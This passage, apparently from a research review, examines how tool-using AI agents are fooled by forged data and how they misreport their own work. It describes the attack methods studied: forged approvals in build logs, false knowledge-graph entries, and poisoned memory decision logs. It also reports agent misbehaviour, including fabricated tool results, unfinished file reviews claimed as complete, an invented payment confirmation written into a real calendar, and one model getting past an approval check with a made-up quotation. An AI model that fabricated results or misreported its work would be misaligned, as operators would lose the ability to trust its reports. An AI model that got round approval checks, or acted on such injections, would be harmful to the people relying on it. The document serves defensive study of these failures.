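All four newer models judged claims better than their predecessors. GPT also became much better at avoiding loops, while DeepSeek and Qwen changed little and Claude did much worse. Claude's result may be due to the newer model using its tools more, rather than being easier to fool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often relied on what it already knew instead of following references, but in the runs where it did retrieve a paper and follow a reference, it entered a loop 50.9% of the time.

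Llama-3, the fifth model in the first group, entered loops in only 5.6% of runs, but this low rate is not evidence of good judgment. In a sample of 450 runs, it used its tools properly in just eight, and it entered a loop in seven of those. A release agent that never opened the build log would likewise not be misled by forged lines in it.

The newer models' entry rate averaged 72.7%, which Zhan and colleagues call "essentially unchanged". That is true only if the older group excludes Llama-3. With Llama-3 included, the older group averages 59%. They also argue that resisting false passages and resisting loops are separate abilities, because features that predicted one kind of failure predicted the other barely better than chance. The results for whole models fit this less well, since among the four older agents that used their tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant to both attacks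 and Qwen2.5 the least.

### False entries in a code database

In POTEMKIN, an agent counts as badly deceived if it accepts false passages more than half the time. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an acceptance rate of 100%. The experiments used a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the relations between them. This one describes a large body of software, with about 42 million entries for items such as functions and packages, and links that show which function calls which. Software engineers' agents query it to answer questions about the code.

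The attacker in this study can write to the database. This access was not hard to get in the system studied, because all connected tools shared one database session and anyone logged in could use it to make changes.

The main scenario used three false entries, which together indicated that a program protected against SQL injection by cleaning users' input before passing it to a database. The cleaning function did not exist. Before the forgery, the agent said it could not confirm any such protection. Afterwards, it traced the false chain of calls and concluded that the risk appeared to be mitigated. In a follow-up test, the agent also searched the project's work records and found no trace of the function. It kept its conclusion and dismissed this gap on the grounds that not every code change appears in such records.

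Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues then ran the scenario 30 times on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One run timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269. That count includes answers that agreed with the claim but added caveats. On a stricter count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 80% of runs and the other eight models in 100%. All 269 runs used the same well-made forgery, so they show that the models respond to it consistently but are much weaker evidence about forgeries in general. The attack also succeeded in every run of a second scenario, which used a fake new version of a software package.

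The acceptance rate depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. The 100% rate came from asking directly whether SQL injection was mitigated. When they asked for an analysis of the program's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had not necessarily detected a problem, since an open question leaves room for a hedged answer. A release agent is in a worse position because it has to give a yes-or-no answer about whether somebody has approved a change.

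How carefully the attacker wrote the entry mattered just as much. In tests on three models, none accepted an entry with a suspicious name. They accepted entries with a plausible but slightly flawed name, such as one with the wrong file extension, 15% to 32% of the time, and entries that followed the project's conventions 100% of the time. Writing an entry of that last kind required competence but no inside knowledge of the model.

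Another scenario resembles the false approval in the build log. The attacker edited the entry for an existing function so that it appeared to have passed a review by the security team. Three models accepted the false approval in 97–100% of runs, even when they could also see the original entry. They took the difference for an ordinary update. When false entries recommended plainly insecure code, the models accepted them in only 0–20% of runs. They could recognise bad code from its content, but nothing in the content of a false approval shows that it is false.

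The researchers also varied how the false data reached the model. GPT-5.1 never accepted it in 30 runs when it came as ordinary text in the user's message, but accepted it every time when it came through a tool. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it almost always either way. The GPT-5.1 result does not necessarily contradict the finding of Ye and colleagues that models go by the style of a text more than by its tags, because the two versions of the false data differed in wording and format as well as in channel, and Ye and colleagues studied much smaller models. A tester who pastes a forged log into a chat window and sees the model reject it has not shown that an agent would reject the same log.

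### From success rates to frequency in use

These rates all assume that the forged text has already reached the agent. How often agents are deceived in practice also depends on what share of the records they read are forged, which none of the three studies measured. If one pull request in 10,000 contained a forged review and such forgeries worked 49% of the time, about one review in 20,000 would go wrong. The first figure is invented and the second comes from a different kind of forgery, so the example only illustrates that deception can be rare even when forgeries have a high success rate. A low overall rate also would not mean that a company targeted by an attacker was safe.

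It is also unclear whether the measured rates are too high or too low for real attacks. The researchers gave their attackers advantages that a real one might lack, such as knowledge of the format or write access to a database. But they mostly fixed the forged text in advance, while a real attacker can see an attempt fail, change the wording and submit another pull request.

When The Hacker News covered agent data injection in July 2026, no one had publicly reported its use outside research. That is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would be hard to notice. In the Claude Code demonstration, the agent's summary described a sensible fix to a login page, and a developer would have had to open the real code to see that anything was wrong.

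## Experiments without an attacker: agents that invent or accept false results

An attack's success rate depends on both how readily the model accepts false data and how convincing the forgery is, as the tests with differently named database entries showed. Experiments without an attacker remove the second factor. The researcher breaks a tool in a fixed way, or leaves every tool working, and compares the agent's report with what happened. These experiments can also detect false reports that the model invents when nothing false has entered its context.

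### Nine ways to break a tool

Kaynar and colleagues built RetryRealistic, a test environment in which agents work with a real file system, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command shell. Software between the agent and its eight tools makes a particular call fail in one of nine ways. Some failures are real. For example, the researchers remove permission to read a file, so the operating system cannot open it for the agent. Other failures copy the message that the real component would give. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up half the time if the agent tries again. The other six faults persist, so the agent must find another route or report that the data are unavailable.

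The 30 tasks need two to seven tool calls, and each has a known answer and another way to reach it. Four agents attempted every task under every compatible fault, three times each, which gave 2,100 faulted runs. A separate model graded the final answers against the known ones. Besides correct and fabricated answers, it recorded honest failures, in which the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. When two other models graded the same runs, they agreed on 94% of them.

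| Agent's model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of each model's failures in which it fabricated a result. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated most often mainly because it failed most often. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but when it failed, it was slightly more likely to state a false result than to admit the failure. Anyone choosing between these two models by their success rates would miss this difference.

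All 2,100 runs use the same 30 tasks, and half of the runs come from two Llama models released in 2024. None of the four models tested was among the strongest of 2026. The percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a current agent fabricates results, but the comparisons between faults are more likely to apply to current agents.

### Refused access and partial data

Fabrication depended heavily on what the broken tool returned.

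| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 63% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 37% |
| File permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 16% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 37% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 33% |
| Authentication refused | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 20% |
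| Command exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 27% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 14% |

In a partial-data fault, the call seems to succeed but the result is incomplete or altered. The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect. In 17 of the 324 runs the agent never made the affected call, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. If none of those 101 runs ended in fabrication, the rate in the other 223 was 56%.

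When authentication failed, the agent received a plain refusal, such as the web error code 401. Agents fabricated in 13.2% of these runs, about the same as the 13.5% average for all faults other than partial data. But four in five failures after refused authentication were honest, compared with fewer than two in five after partial data.

In the build example, if the login service refuses the build agent, the agent will most likely report that it could not log in, because "access denied" is hard to mistake for success. If the test tool returns results for only half the tests, and all of those passed, the agent can easily write that the tests passed. None of the nine faults that Kaynar and colleagues tested returned a false success message for an action. A false "login accepted" may be as easy to believe as partial data, because neither signals a failure.

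The honest failures after a denied file permission also depended on a test rule that prevented agents from changing permissions themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers under this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as recovery in the test, but in a company, an agent that gives itself access to a file might be exceeding its authority.

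Kaynar and colleagues correctly conclude that the type of fault affects how an agent fails more than the model does, but both effects are small. The fault explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%. Most of the rest comes from the particular task and chance. When the partial-data fault is excluded, fabrication rates for the other faults range only from 6% to 16%, a narrower spread than between models.

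### How a truncated table becomes a false total

Silent ingestion depends on faulty data looking complete. In the revenue example, the test software returned half of the table as a normal result. The result was still a valid table, so nothing in the agent's context indicated that rows were missing. The agent added up the rows it had correctly, and its only error was claiming that the total covered all rows.

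Reading the file again would have returned the same short table, because this fault persists. To expose the error, the agent needed a different check, such as counting the file's lines with a shell command.

In the runs with persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated results 7.0% of the time, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. The agents that retried more failed honestly 82.2% of the time. This suggests that agents don't fabricate because they have tried a broken tool repeatedly and are running short of steps. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

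This is weaker evidence that retrying prevents fabrication. A partial result never looks like a failed call, so nearly all the partial-data runs fall into the group with few retries and raise that group's fabrication rate. Without them, it would be about 15%. When access was denied outright, agents fabricated in 11–15% of runs however many times they retried.

A further experiment by Kaynar and colleagues gives the best evidence that the content of a tool's output affects whether agents fabricate. They kept the tasks, the affected call and the persistence of the fault the same, and changed only the text that the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after receiving misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a denial. Attack studies rarely allow such a clean comparison, because a better forgery usually differs from a worse one in several ways.

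The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated results in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a denial. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a denial, so a small model may invent a result even when it has no data.

### The effect of reasoning and of an instruction to be honest

The agents normally wrote out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before each action. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, the share of correct answers stayed almost the same (45.6% with reasoning, 45.5% without), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% and honest failures fell by about the same amount. Reasoning therefore helped these agents notice when they had not solved a task, though it didn't help them solve more tasks overall. The effects were largest on partial data (38% fabricated with reasoning, 52% without) and malformed output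 (16% and 28%).

Adding an instruction never to invent a value had a smaller effect, lowering fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. It roughly halved fabrication after refused authentication, from 13% to 7%, but did not reduce it with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that has not detected missing rows has no cue to apply the instruction. Having a second model monitor the agents also reduced fabrication, but again helped least with partial data.

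More reasoning does not always mean fewer false reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares what agents claim to have completed with the state of the system afterwards. In its simulated customer service tests, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, at 79%, and its reasoning tended to justify the claim of completion instead of checking it. This does not contradict the result of Kaynar and colleagues, who compared each agent with and without written reasoning, because a model can report more honestly with reasoning than without it and still do worse than other models.

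### A genuine result for the wrong item

A tool can also return a complete and genuine record of the wrong thing, as with the archive scans that Jeffries described. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, created this error deliberately, using simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The test software changed one detail of an agent's first tool call before running it, for example replacing London with Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The changed call was still valid, so the tool returned an ordinary result.

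Gurram ran seven models on the same tasks with and without the change, giving 1,085 pairs of runs. Because the tools were simulated, a program could recompute the correct output and check the agent's calls and answer against it. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. These rates include many runs in which the agent never made a working call, so the change had nothing to affect.

In the 376 pairs where the changed call ran and no call failed its format check, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 277 tasks the agents solved without the change, they got 186 wrong with it. This comparison is less reliable than the overall one because the selection of pairs depends on what happened in the changed runs. Even so, agents rarely recovered by noticing the wrong result and making the call again. In most of these failures, the agent had asked for the right city or date, so its own request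 gave it no reason to doubt the reply.

A panel of three language models graded the same answers and missed most of the added errors, reporting an increase of only 2.5 percentage points. The models had a description of each task but not the correct tool output, so a plausible answer with the wrong temperature often looked no worse to them than a correct one.

### Results from tools that never ran

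Gurram also counted how often agents reported a tool's result without running any tool. A run counted as fabricated if the logs contained no tool output but the final answer asserted a result or action that required a tool. Refusals, empty answers, unfilled placeholders and statements of intent were excluded. Some tasks asked the agent to create an appointment or place an order, so the count includes claims of actions as well as invented data.

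Across 13 models, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Most models had 200 runs each, but GPT-4o had only 50, so its true rate could be as high as 7%. None of the models was newer than 2025.

The harness caused much of this. No tool ran in 469 runs by models from commercial developers, and in 462 of those the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the final answer and ended the task before running the tool, so the answer gave the result the model expected. In the build example, an agent would write a login request, write that the login succeeded, and finish before anything contacted the login service. A harness could prevent this by stopping the model after each tool request. The open model Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5%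 when it used its built-in format for calling tools.

Models behaved differently from one another when no tool had run, so the harness does not explain everything. According to one model judge, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated a result in 28 of its 30 runs without a tool call, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 29 of 120. GPT-4.1-mini's overall fabrication rate was low, at 11%, mainly because it seldom skipped the tool.

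A benchmark that checks only the final answer can reward agents for inventing results. Across 306 ordinary runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under simple text matching but 5.6% when a program checked its actual tool calls, because it had run no tool in 94% of the runs. Its answers passed text matching because they repeated the right city or event name from the request.

To see whether simulated tools had distorted the results, Gurram ran four OpenAI models on 80 other tasks, once with simulated tools and once with real web search, file reading and code execution. The fabrication rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference well within the preset margin of 10 percentage points. For GPT-4.1 alone, the rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools, too large a gap to call the two conditions equivalent. The overall similarity is unsurprising because an agent that never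 calls a tool can hardly respond to whether the tool is real.

Humans have not yet labelled these runs for fabrication, so Gurram could check the rule only against labels from two OpenAI language models. Both models also labelled as fabricated nearly everything the rule marked, but the rule missed about a third of the cases that one of them found. The published rates are therefore probably too low. Human labels would help only if the labellers could see the logs. In a related exercise, three people judged whether answers were correct using only a description of each task. Their majority verdict disagreed with the checking program in 18 cases, and in eight of those the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result.

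### Unfinished reviews reported as complete

Newer models also misreport their work when every tool works. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files. One of the five assignments, deciding whether to ship a payment service, resembled the release agent's job. The files fitted within each model's context, and the researchers prompted each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

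The test was lenient, since a file counted as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result. Even so, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Reviews left incomplete | Of these, falsely claimed complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
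|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Gemini's figures come from only 40 runs, because it refused the three assignments that involved security or risk. The others had 100 runs each.

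Silent ingestion cannot explain these results, because the agent's context already contained an accurate list of the files it had opened. Keeping forged text out of the context would not have prevented any of the false claims. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

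The rates might be lower on other kinds of work, because all five assignments involve reading many files, where skipping some is easy and may even be sensible. A single model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each report was misleading, but this task was fairly mechanical because software had already established which files the agent had opened.

Checking the outcome of a task is not enough to catch this kind of error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete its task and still misdescribe what it observed or produced. In the build example, the new version might work even though the agent never ran the tests it listed.

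### Developers' own measurements

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, and some now cover false reports of completed work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how often a model working on coding tasks falsely claims that it completed an action, had access to a tool, ran a check or is still working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the model received a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as Astra.

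These ratios suggest a large improvement, but they do not measure how often Astra misreports its work in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. This result comes from an automated audit that Anthropic says includes relatively few very long tasks, where a false claim of completion would be hardest for a person to notice. Anthropic's internal monitoring also found a case in which Fable 5.1 got past an approval check by supplying a quotation the user had never written.

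Results for the same model can differ greatly between tests. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of runs. The 4.6% and 39% figures could both be right, since the tasks and definitions differ, but a company relying on the lower one could badly underestimate how often the model would falsely claim to have completed a long file review.

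## How a false record passes from one agent to the next

An agent's false report does more damage when another agent relies on it, because the second agent usually gets the claim without the evidence that could show it is false. In the build example, suppose the build agent opens a file in the proposed change and finds text that looks like an accepted login followed by an approval. Its context still contains the call that opened the file, so a careful model could tell that the text came from a contributor. The build agent might note in its reasoning that an administrator "appears to have" approved the change.

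The log has room for only one short line per event, so the build agent records an accepted login and an approved change. The release agent then repeats both to its operator as fact. Both agents only summarise what they read, but their summaries leave out the doubt and the raw output. This kind of handoff normally loses four pieces of information.

| Lost at the handoff | What it could have revealed |
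|---|---|
| The exact call | The build agent opened a file and never contacted the login service, or it contacted a test server |
| The exit status, a number that a program returns when it ends | No login program ran, so there was no status |
| The source | The text came from a contributor's file |
| The time | The approval was older than the latest version of the change |

No single item exposes every kind of false record. A login to the test server would return a normal exit status at a plausible time, so only the exact call would show which server it was. The items help only if the harness records them, because a build agent that writes them itself can copy a false source and time from the forgery. For this reason, some designs have agents pass on signed receipts.

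*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) found that messages between agents often left out crucial information such as account credentials. An agent that lacks a password soon finds out because its login fails, but no error occurs when a message leaves out where an approval came from.

### An unseen booking in a real calendar

The next reader may also find the false claim in a calendar or database, with no message from the agent that made it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, with no attacker involved. They designed 12 tasks, and each institute built its own test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task,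 for a total of 720 runs. A language model graded the runs. People reviewed 10% of them, then searched other runs for the unusual behaviour they had found.

In one task, the agent had to book a flight through a web browser, pay for it and add it to a calendar other people could see. In the run that Baek and colleagues describe, the agent clicked the "Pay" button. The browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. No tool result contained that message, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form.

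The agent clicked something else, again skipped the snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two events in a real Google Calendar, with a reservation number, flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. It had never seen any of those details in a tool result.

This is a single trace, chosen as an illustration, and Baek and colleagues don't report how often agents invented a page. It does show how a false claim can gain a more credible source. The calendar service worked correctly and stored what the agent sent. A colleague or a travel agent program that later opens the calendar finds a properly formatted entry from a reliable service and no sign that the agent skipped the check.

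In another run, an agent had to email a new employee with the staff handbook attached. The agent noted in its reasoning that it could not read the handbook file and would not be able to attach it, but it still told the employee in the email that the handbook was attached.

### Forged work in an agent's memory

One session of an agent can also mislead a later one. Many agents save notes in persistent memory, and when a new task starts, the software retrieves the notes most similar to the task and adds them to the context. Some notes are facts about the world, and others are decision logs, which record what the agent has already checked or decided. A later session may treat these logs as a reason not to repeat the work.

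In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forged such decision logs. They assume an attacker who can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin or a store shared by several users or agents. The attacker first adds three entries that record a certain kind of data as already validated by earlier components, though none contains an instruction to skip a check. The attacker then adds ten more entries, each describing the practice as consistent with a growing number of previous runs. These extra entries make the agent more likely to retrieve a forgery and make the false practice look well established.

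The main test used a health-records agent that had to validate patient data before importing it into a database. The other two agents answered questions and shopped online. Karamchandani and colleagues ran each task once with an empty memory and once with the forged entries, in 50 trials per agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully with the empty memory but did what the attacker wanted with the forged entries. The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

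| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The health-records figures were the same on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which are also from 2024. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference between the agents to the other evidence each one had. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages and the shopping agent had three product listings, but the health-records agent had nothing that contradicted the forgery. It also faced a simple choice about whether to import the data directly. The release agent is more like the health-records agent, since it must decide whether to publish and has only the log as evidence.

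The comparison with an empty memory probably favours the attacker, because an agent in use for months would also have genuine entries about careful checks and could retrieve those instead of the forged ones.

A-MemGuard, an existing defence, looks for entries that disagree with the majority, and it failed because the attacker had written most of the entries. SENTINEL, designed by Karamchandani and colleagues, filters entries in five stages. One stage checks each entry's declared source, but the attacker had labelled the forgeries as the agent's own work. Only the last stage mattered in these tests. The attack on the health-records agent succeeded every time without that stage and never succeeded when it was the only stage in use.

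The last stage scores each entry from 0 to 1 on five warning signs and rejects it if the average exceeds 0.5. For one sign, the software checks a claim against the memory itself, so if an entry cites 15 previous runs, it counts the matching entries. Most of the other signs concern wording, such as stock phrases about established practice. Karamchandani and colleagues compiled the list of phrases from their own attack's templates, so the low success rates are partly due to a filter built for these particular forgeries. The filter rejected none of 326 harmless entries, but it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and rephrased the forgeries.

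They did not test a memory shared by several agents, where one forged entry could mislead every agent that retrieves it. Each agent might then save a new note citing the same false precedent.

### Damaged messages between agents

Researchers have also tested whole teams of agents by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and observing the effect. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 faults and injects them into three multi-agent designs. One fault can turn a statement that something is "likely" into a definite one, the same loss of doubt as in the build example. Another removes essential constraints from a plan before the next agent reads it. A third, called blind trust, adds an instruction to believe everything a particular agent reports.

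More advanced models were better at reasoning about faulty content but more vulnerable to corrupted instructions, because they followed instructions more strictly. If developers have told a release agent to rely on the build log, a stronger model might follow that instruction more faithfully and be no safer than a weaker one.

None of the 15 faults is specifically a false claim that an action succeeded. The closest fault includes the loss of doubt and can also replace verified facts with plausible false ones. No published experiment appears to have measured how many later agents act on false claims of completion planted in one agent's report.

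*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of messages between agents, examines a related problem by removing evidence. It covers more than 29,000 executions of 100 tasks in web use, software engineering and office work. A worker agent did each task and sent its evidence to an agent that made the final decision, in most designs through a separate verifier. Software between the agents dropped, delayed, shortened or altered particular messages. The three models tested included DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, both from 2026.

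Zhou and colleagues called a failure silent if nothing rejected the message or stopped the run when the fault occurred, and the task failed later. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Outdated message delivered again | 10.0% |
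| Evidence message lost or past its deadline | 0% |

The receiving agent or its software notices when a message fails to arrive, but the agent usually carries on when a message arrives normally with its evidence missing. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required evidence fields, although its instructions were to reject it. The worker's answer was correct, and the run counted as a failure only because the task also required evidence. The study's failure rates therefore overstate how often the teams gave wrong answers. Requiring the evidence is still the right standard for an approval that unlocks a software release.

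These faults are accidents in transmission that happened after the worker had done its job properly. A false claim of completion starts with the worker, so it would probably be at least as hard to notice.

### A deletion that never happened

In a live experiment, a false claim of completion apparently reached another agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and command shells, and let them talk to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make them misbehave.

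One researcher emailed an agent named Ash a made-up password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After some discussion, it reset its local mail program, which cut off its own access to the account, and claimed that the secret was gone. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there.

The next day the owner asked Ash to summarise events and post about them, and Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent outside the experiment then put Ash on a list of offenders for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". The outside agent, presumably relying on the post, treated the deletion as fact, though anyone who opened the mailbox could have seen that it had not happened.

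Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, and they report no rates. Their experiment had no control condition, and they chose which cases to write up. The experiment shows that an agent's false report can enter another agent's records, but not how often that happens.

### Whether a second agent is a safeguard

People often have a second agent check an unreliable one. Two other episodes from the same experiment show when this works. In one, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents suspected a trick and messaged the Discord account to check. They received a reply saying that it was still their creator, and took this as proof. One of them praised their agreement as "good redundancy". Their conclusion was right, but an impostor in control of the account would have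 given the same answer, so two agents relying on that answer provided little more assurance than one.

In the other episode, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later exchanged summaries, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira became more cautious. The warning was useful because Doug had received the request itself and did not depend on Mira's account.

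Zhou and colleagues tested the same difference under controlled conditions. When they also sent the worker's original message, from before the damage, to the final agent along a second path, 53.0% of runs with a fault still succeeded, compared with about 3% in the two designs with a single path. When the worker itself received bad information, the second path improved success by less than one percentage point. A second copy of the build log would protect the release agent if the log were damaged on the way, but not if the build agent wrote a false line.

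Fresh evidence did help. In one set of 18 runs with a single path, the researchers damaged the evidence and every run failed. When software rejected the damaged evidence and fetched a new reading, every run succeeded, but they all failed again when the same fault also damaged the new reading. The software fetched a new reading only if the first one looked incomplete or inconsistent, so a false approval with every field filled in might never trigger this check.

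Automated graders show the same pattern. The language model that graded the runs for Baek and colleagues detected the missing handbook because it had access to the actual call that sent the email. Gurram's three graders did not have the correct tool output and missed most of the errors.

However, Jia and colleagues report that designs in which agents review and revise each other's work neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused one-way designs to collapse. A second agent can catch many of the faults in their study by reading the text carefully, such as a plan that calls for a tool that doesn't exist or two requirements that contradict each other. A false approval contains no such contradiction, so a reviewer has to check it against something the first agent did not write. For the release agent, that means a read-back check through a connection that the build agent does not control.

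## What human operators see and approve

A company that does not want one agent to check another can ask a person instead. Many agents already pause for approval before they run a command or spend money. The person usually decides based on what is on the screen, most of which comes from the agent or from material the agent has read.

### Who writes the text on the screen

The operator typically sees terminal output, the agent's summary and an approval prompt. Terminal output comes from the programs the agent runs, which may be printing a file or web page that a stranger wrote. The model writes the summary. The harness displays the approval prompt, but the model supplies much of its content, including the command and often a short description of its purpose.

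In the build example, the terminal shows the log with its two false lines. According to the summary, an administrator approved the change, and the prompt is for permission to publish "the approved version". The summary and the prompt are both based on those two lines.

Terminals treat certain control characters as formatting commands, so the text on the screen can differ from the text that the model read. In *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, the security company Trail of Bits recommends neutralising these characters before display, for instance by replacing the one that begins each command with a visible placeholder. This ensures that the operator sees what is in the log, but it does not protect against a false line written in ordinary characters.

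### Prompts that repeat the agent's mistake

Several of the commercial agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked users for approval before acting, but the prompts did not help. When a fake "Read More" button led Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browsing agent, to click "Buy Now", the prompt mentioned only a click on the shopping site and did not name the button. The harness could have named it, because it keeps its own list of the real button that each identifying number refers to.

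In the attack with the false author line, Claude Code's approval prompt showed the exact command, which would install a software package. The description below it was to install the package "as suggested by maintainer", but no maintainer had suggested it. The model had written the description from a context that contained the forged author line, so the user saw a false reason to approve the command.

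The prompt before the malicious merge showed the merge command and the label "Merge PR #6", and nothing in it was false. The reassurance came from the agent's text above the prompt, which said the pull request looked good and described the harmless fix from the forged code review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A merge command looks the same whether the code is harmless or malicious, so the user has to look elsewhere, and the nearest text is the agent's explanation.

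Asking the agent for a longer explanation would not solve this, since the model would write it from the same context. Explanations are more useful when an agent has misunderstood its task or is following a planted instruction, because its stated reasons may show that it is pursuing the wrong goal. An agent misled by forged data is still pursuing the right goal, so its reasons would not reveal the error in this way.

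An automated checker can also miss injected data. Choi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a guard in which a language model reads the agent's whole context and judges whether its actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of their 108 data attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. It identified the injected data as the cause in only one of those 14 cases. It gave unrelated reasons for the other 13, and a reviewer who investigated one of those reasons would probably find nothing wrong and approve the action. With the checker in place, 45.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% without it.

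### How often people notice

No published study appears to have shown operators a forged login or tool result and counted how many noticed. The closest experiments involve other kinds of misleading success.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to write six short functions each with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the built-in checks did not cover, so the checks passed. Participants knew that the checks tested only basic functionality. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

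Participants did some checking beyond what the study required in 65 of the 71 tasks, so carelessness does not explain most of these failures. In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks participants produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Rereading the build log would be a generic check, whereas looking up the session in the login service could expose the false line.

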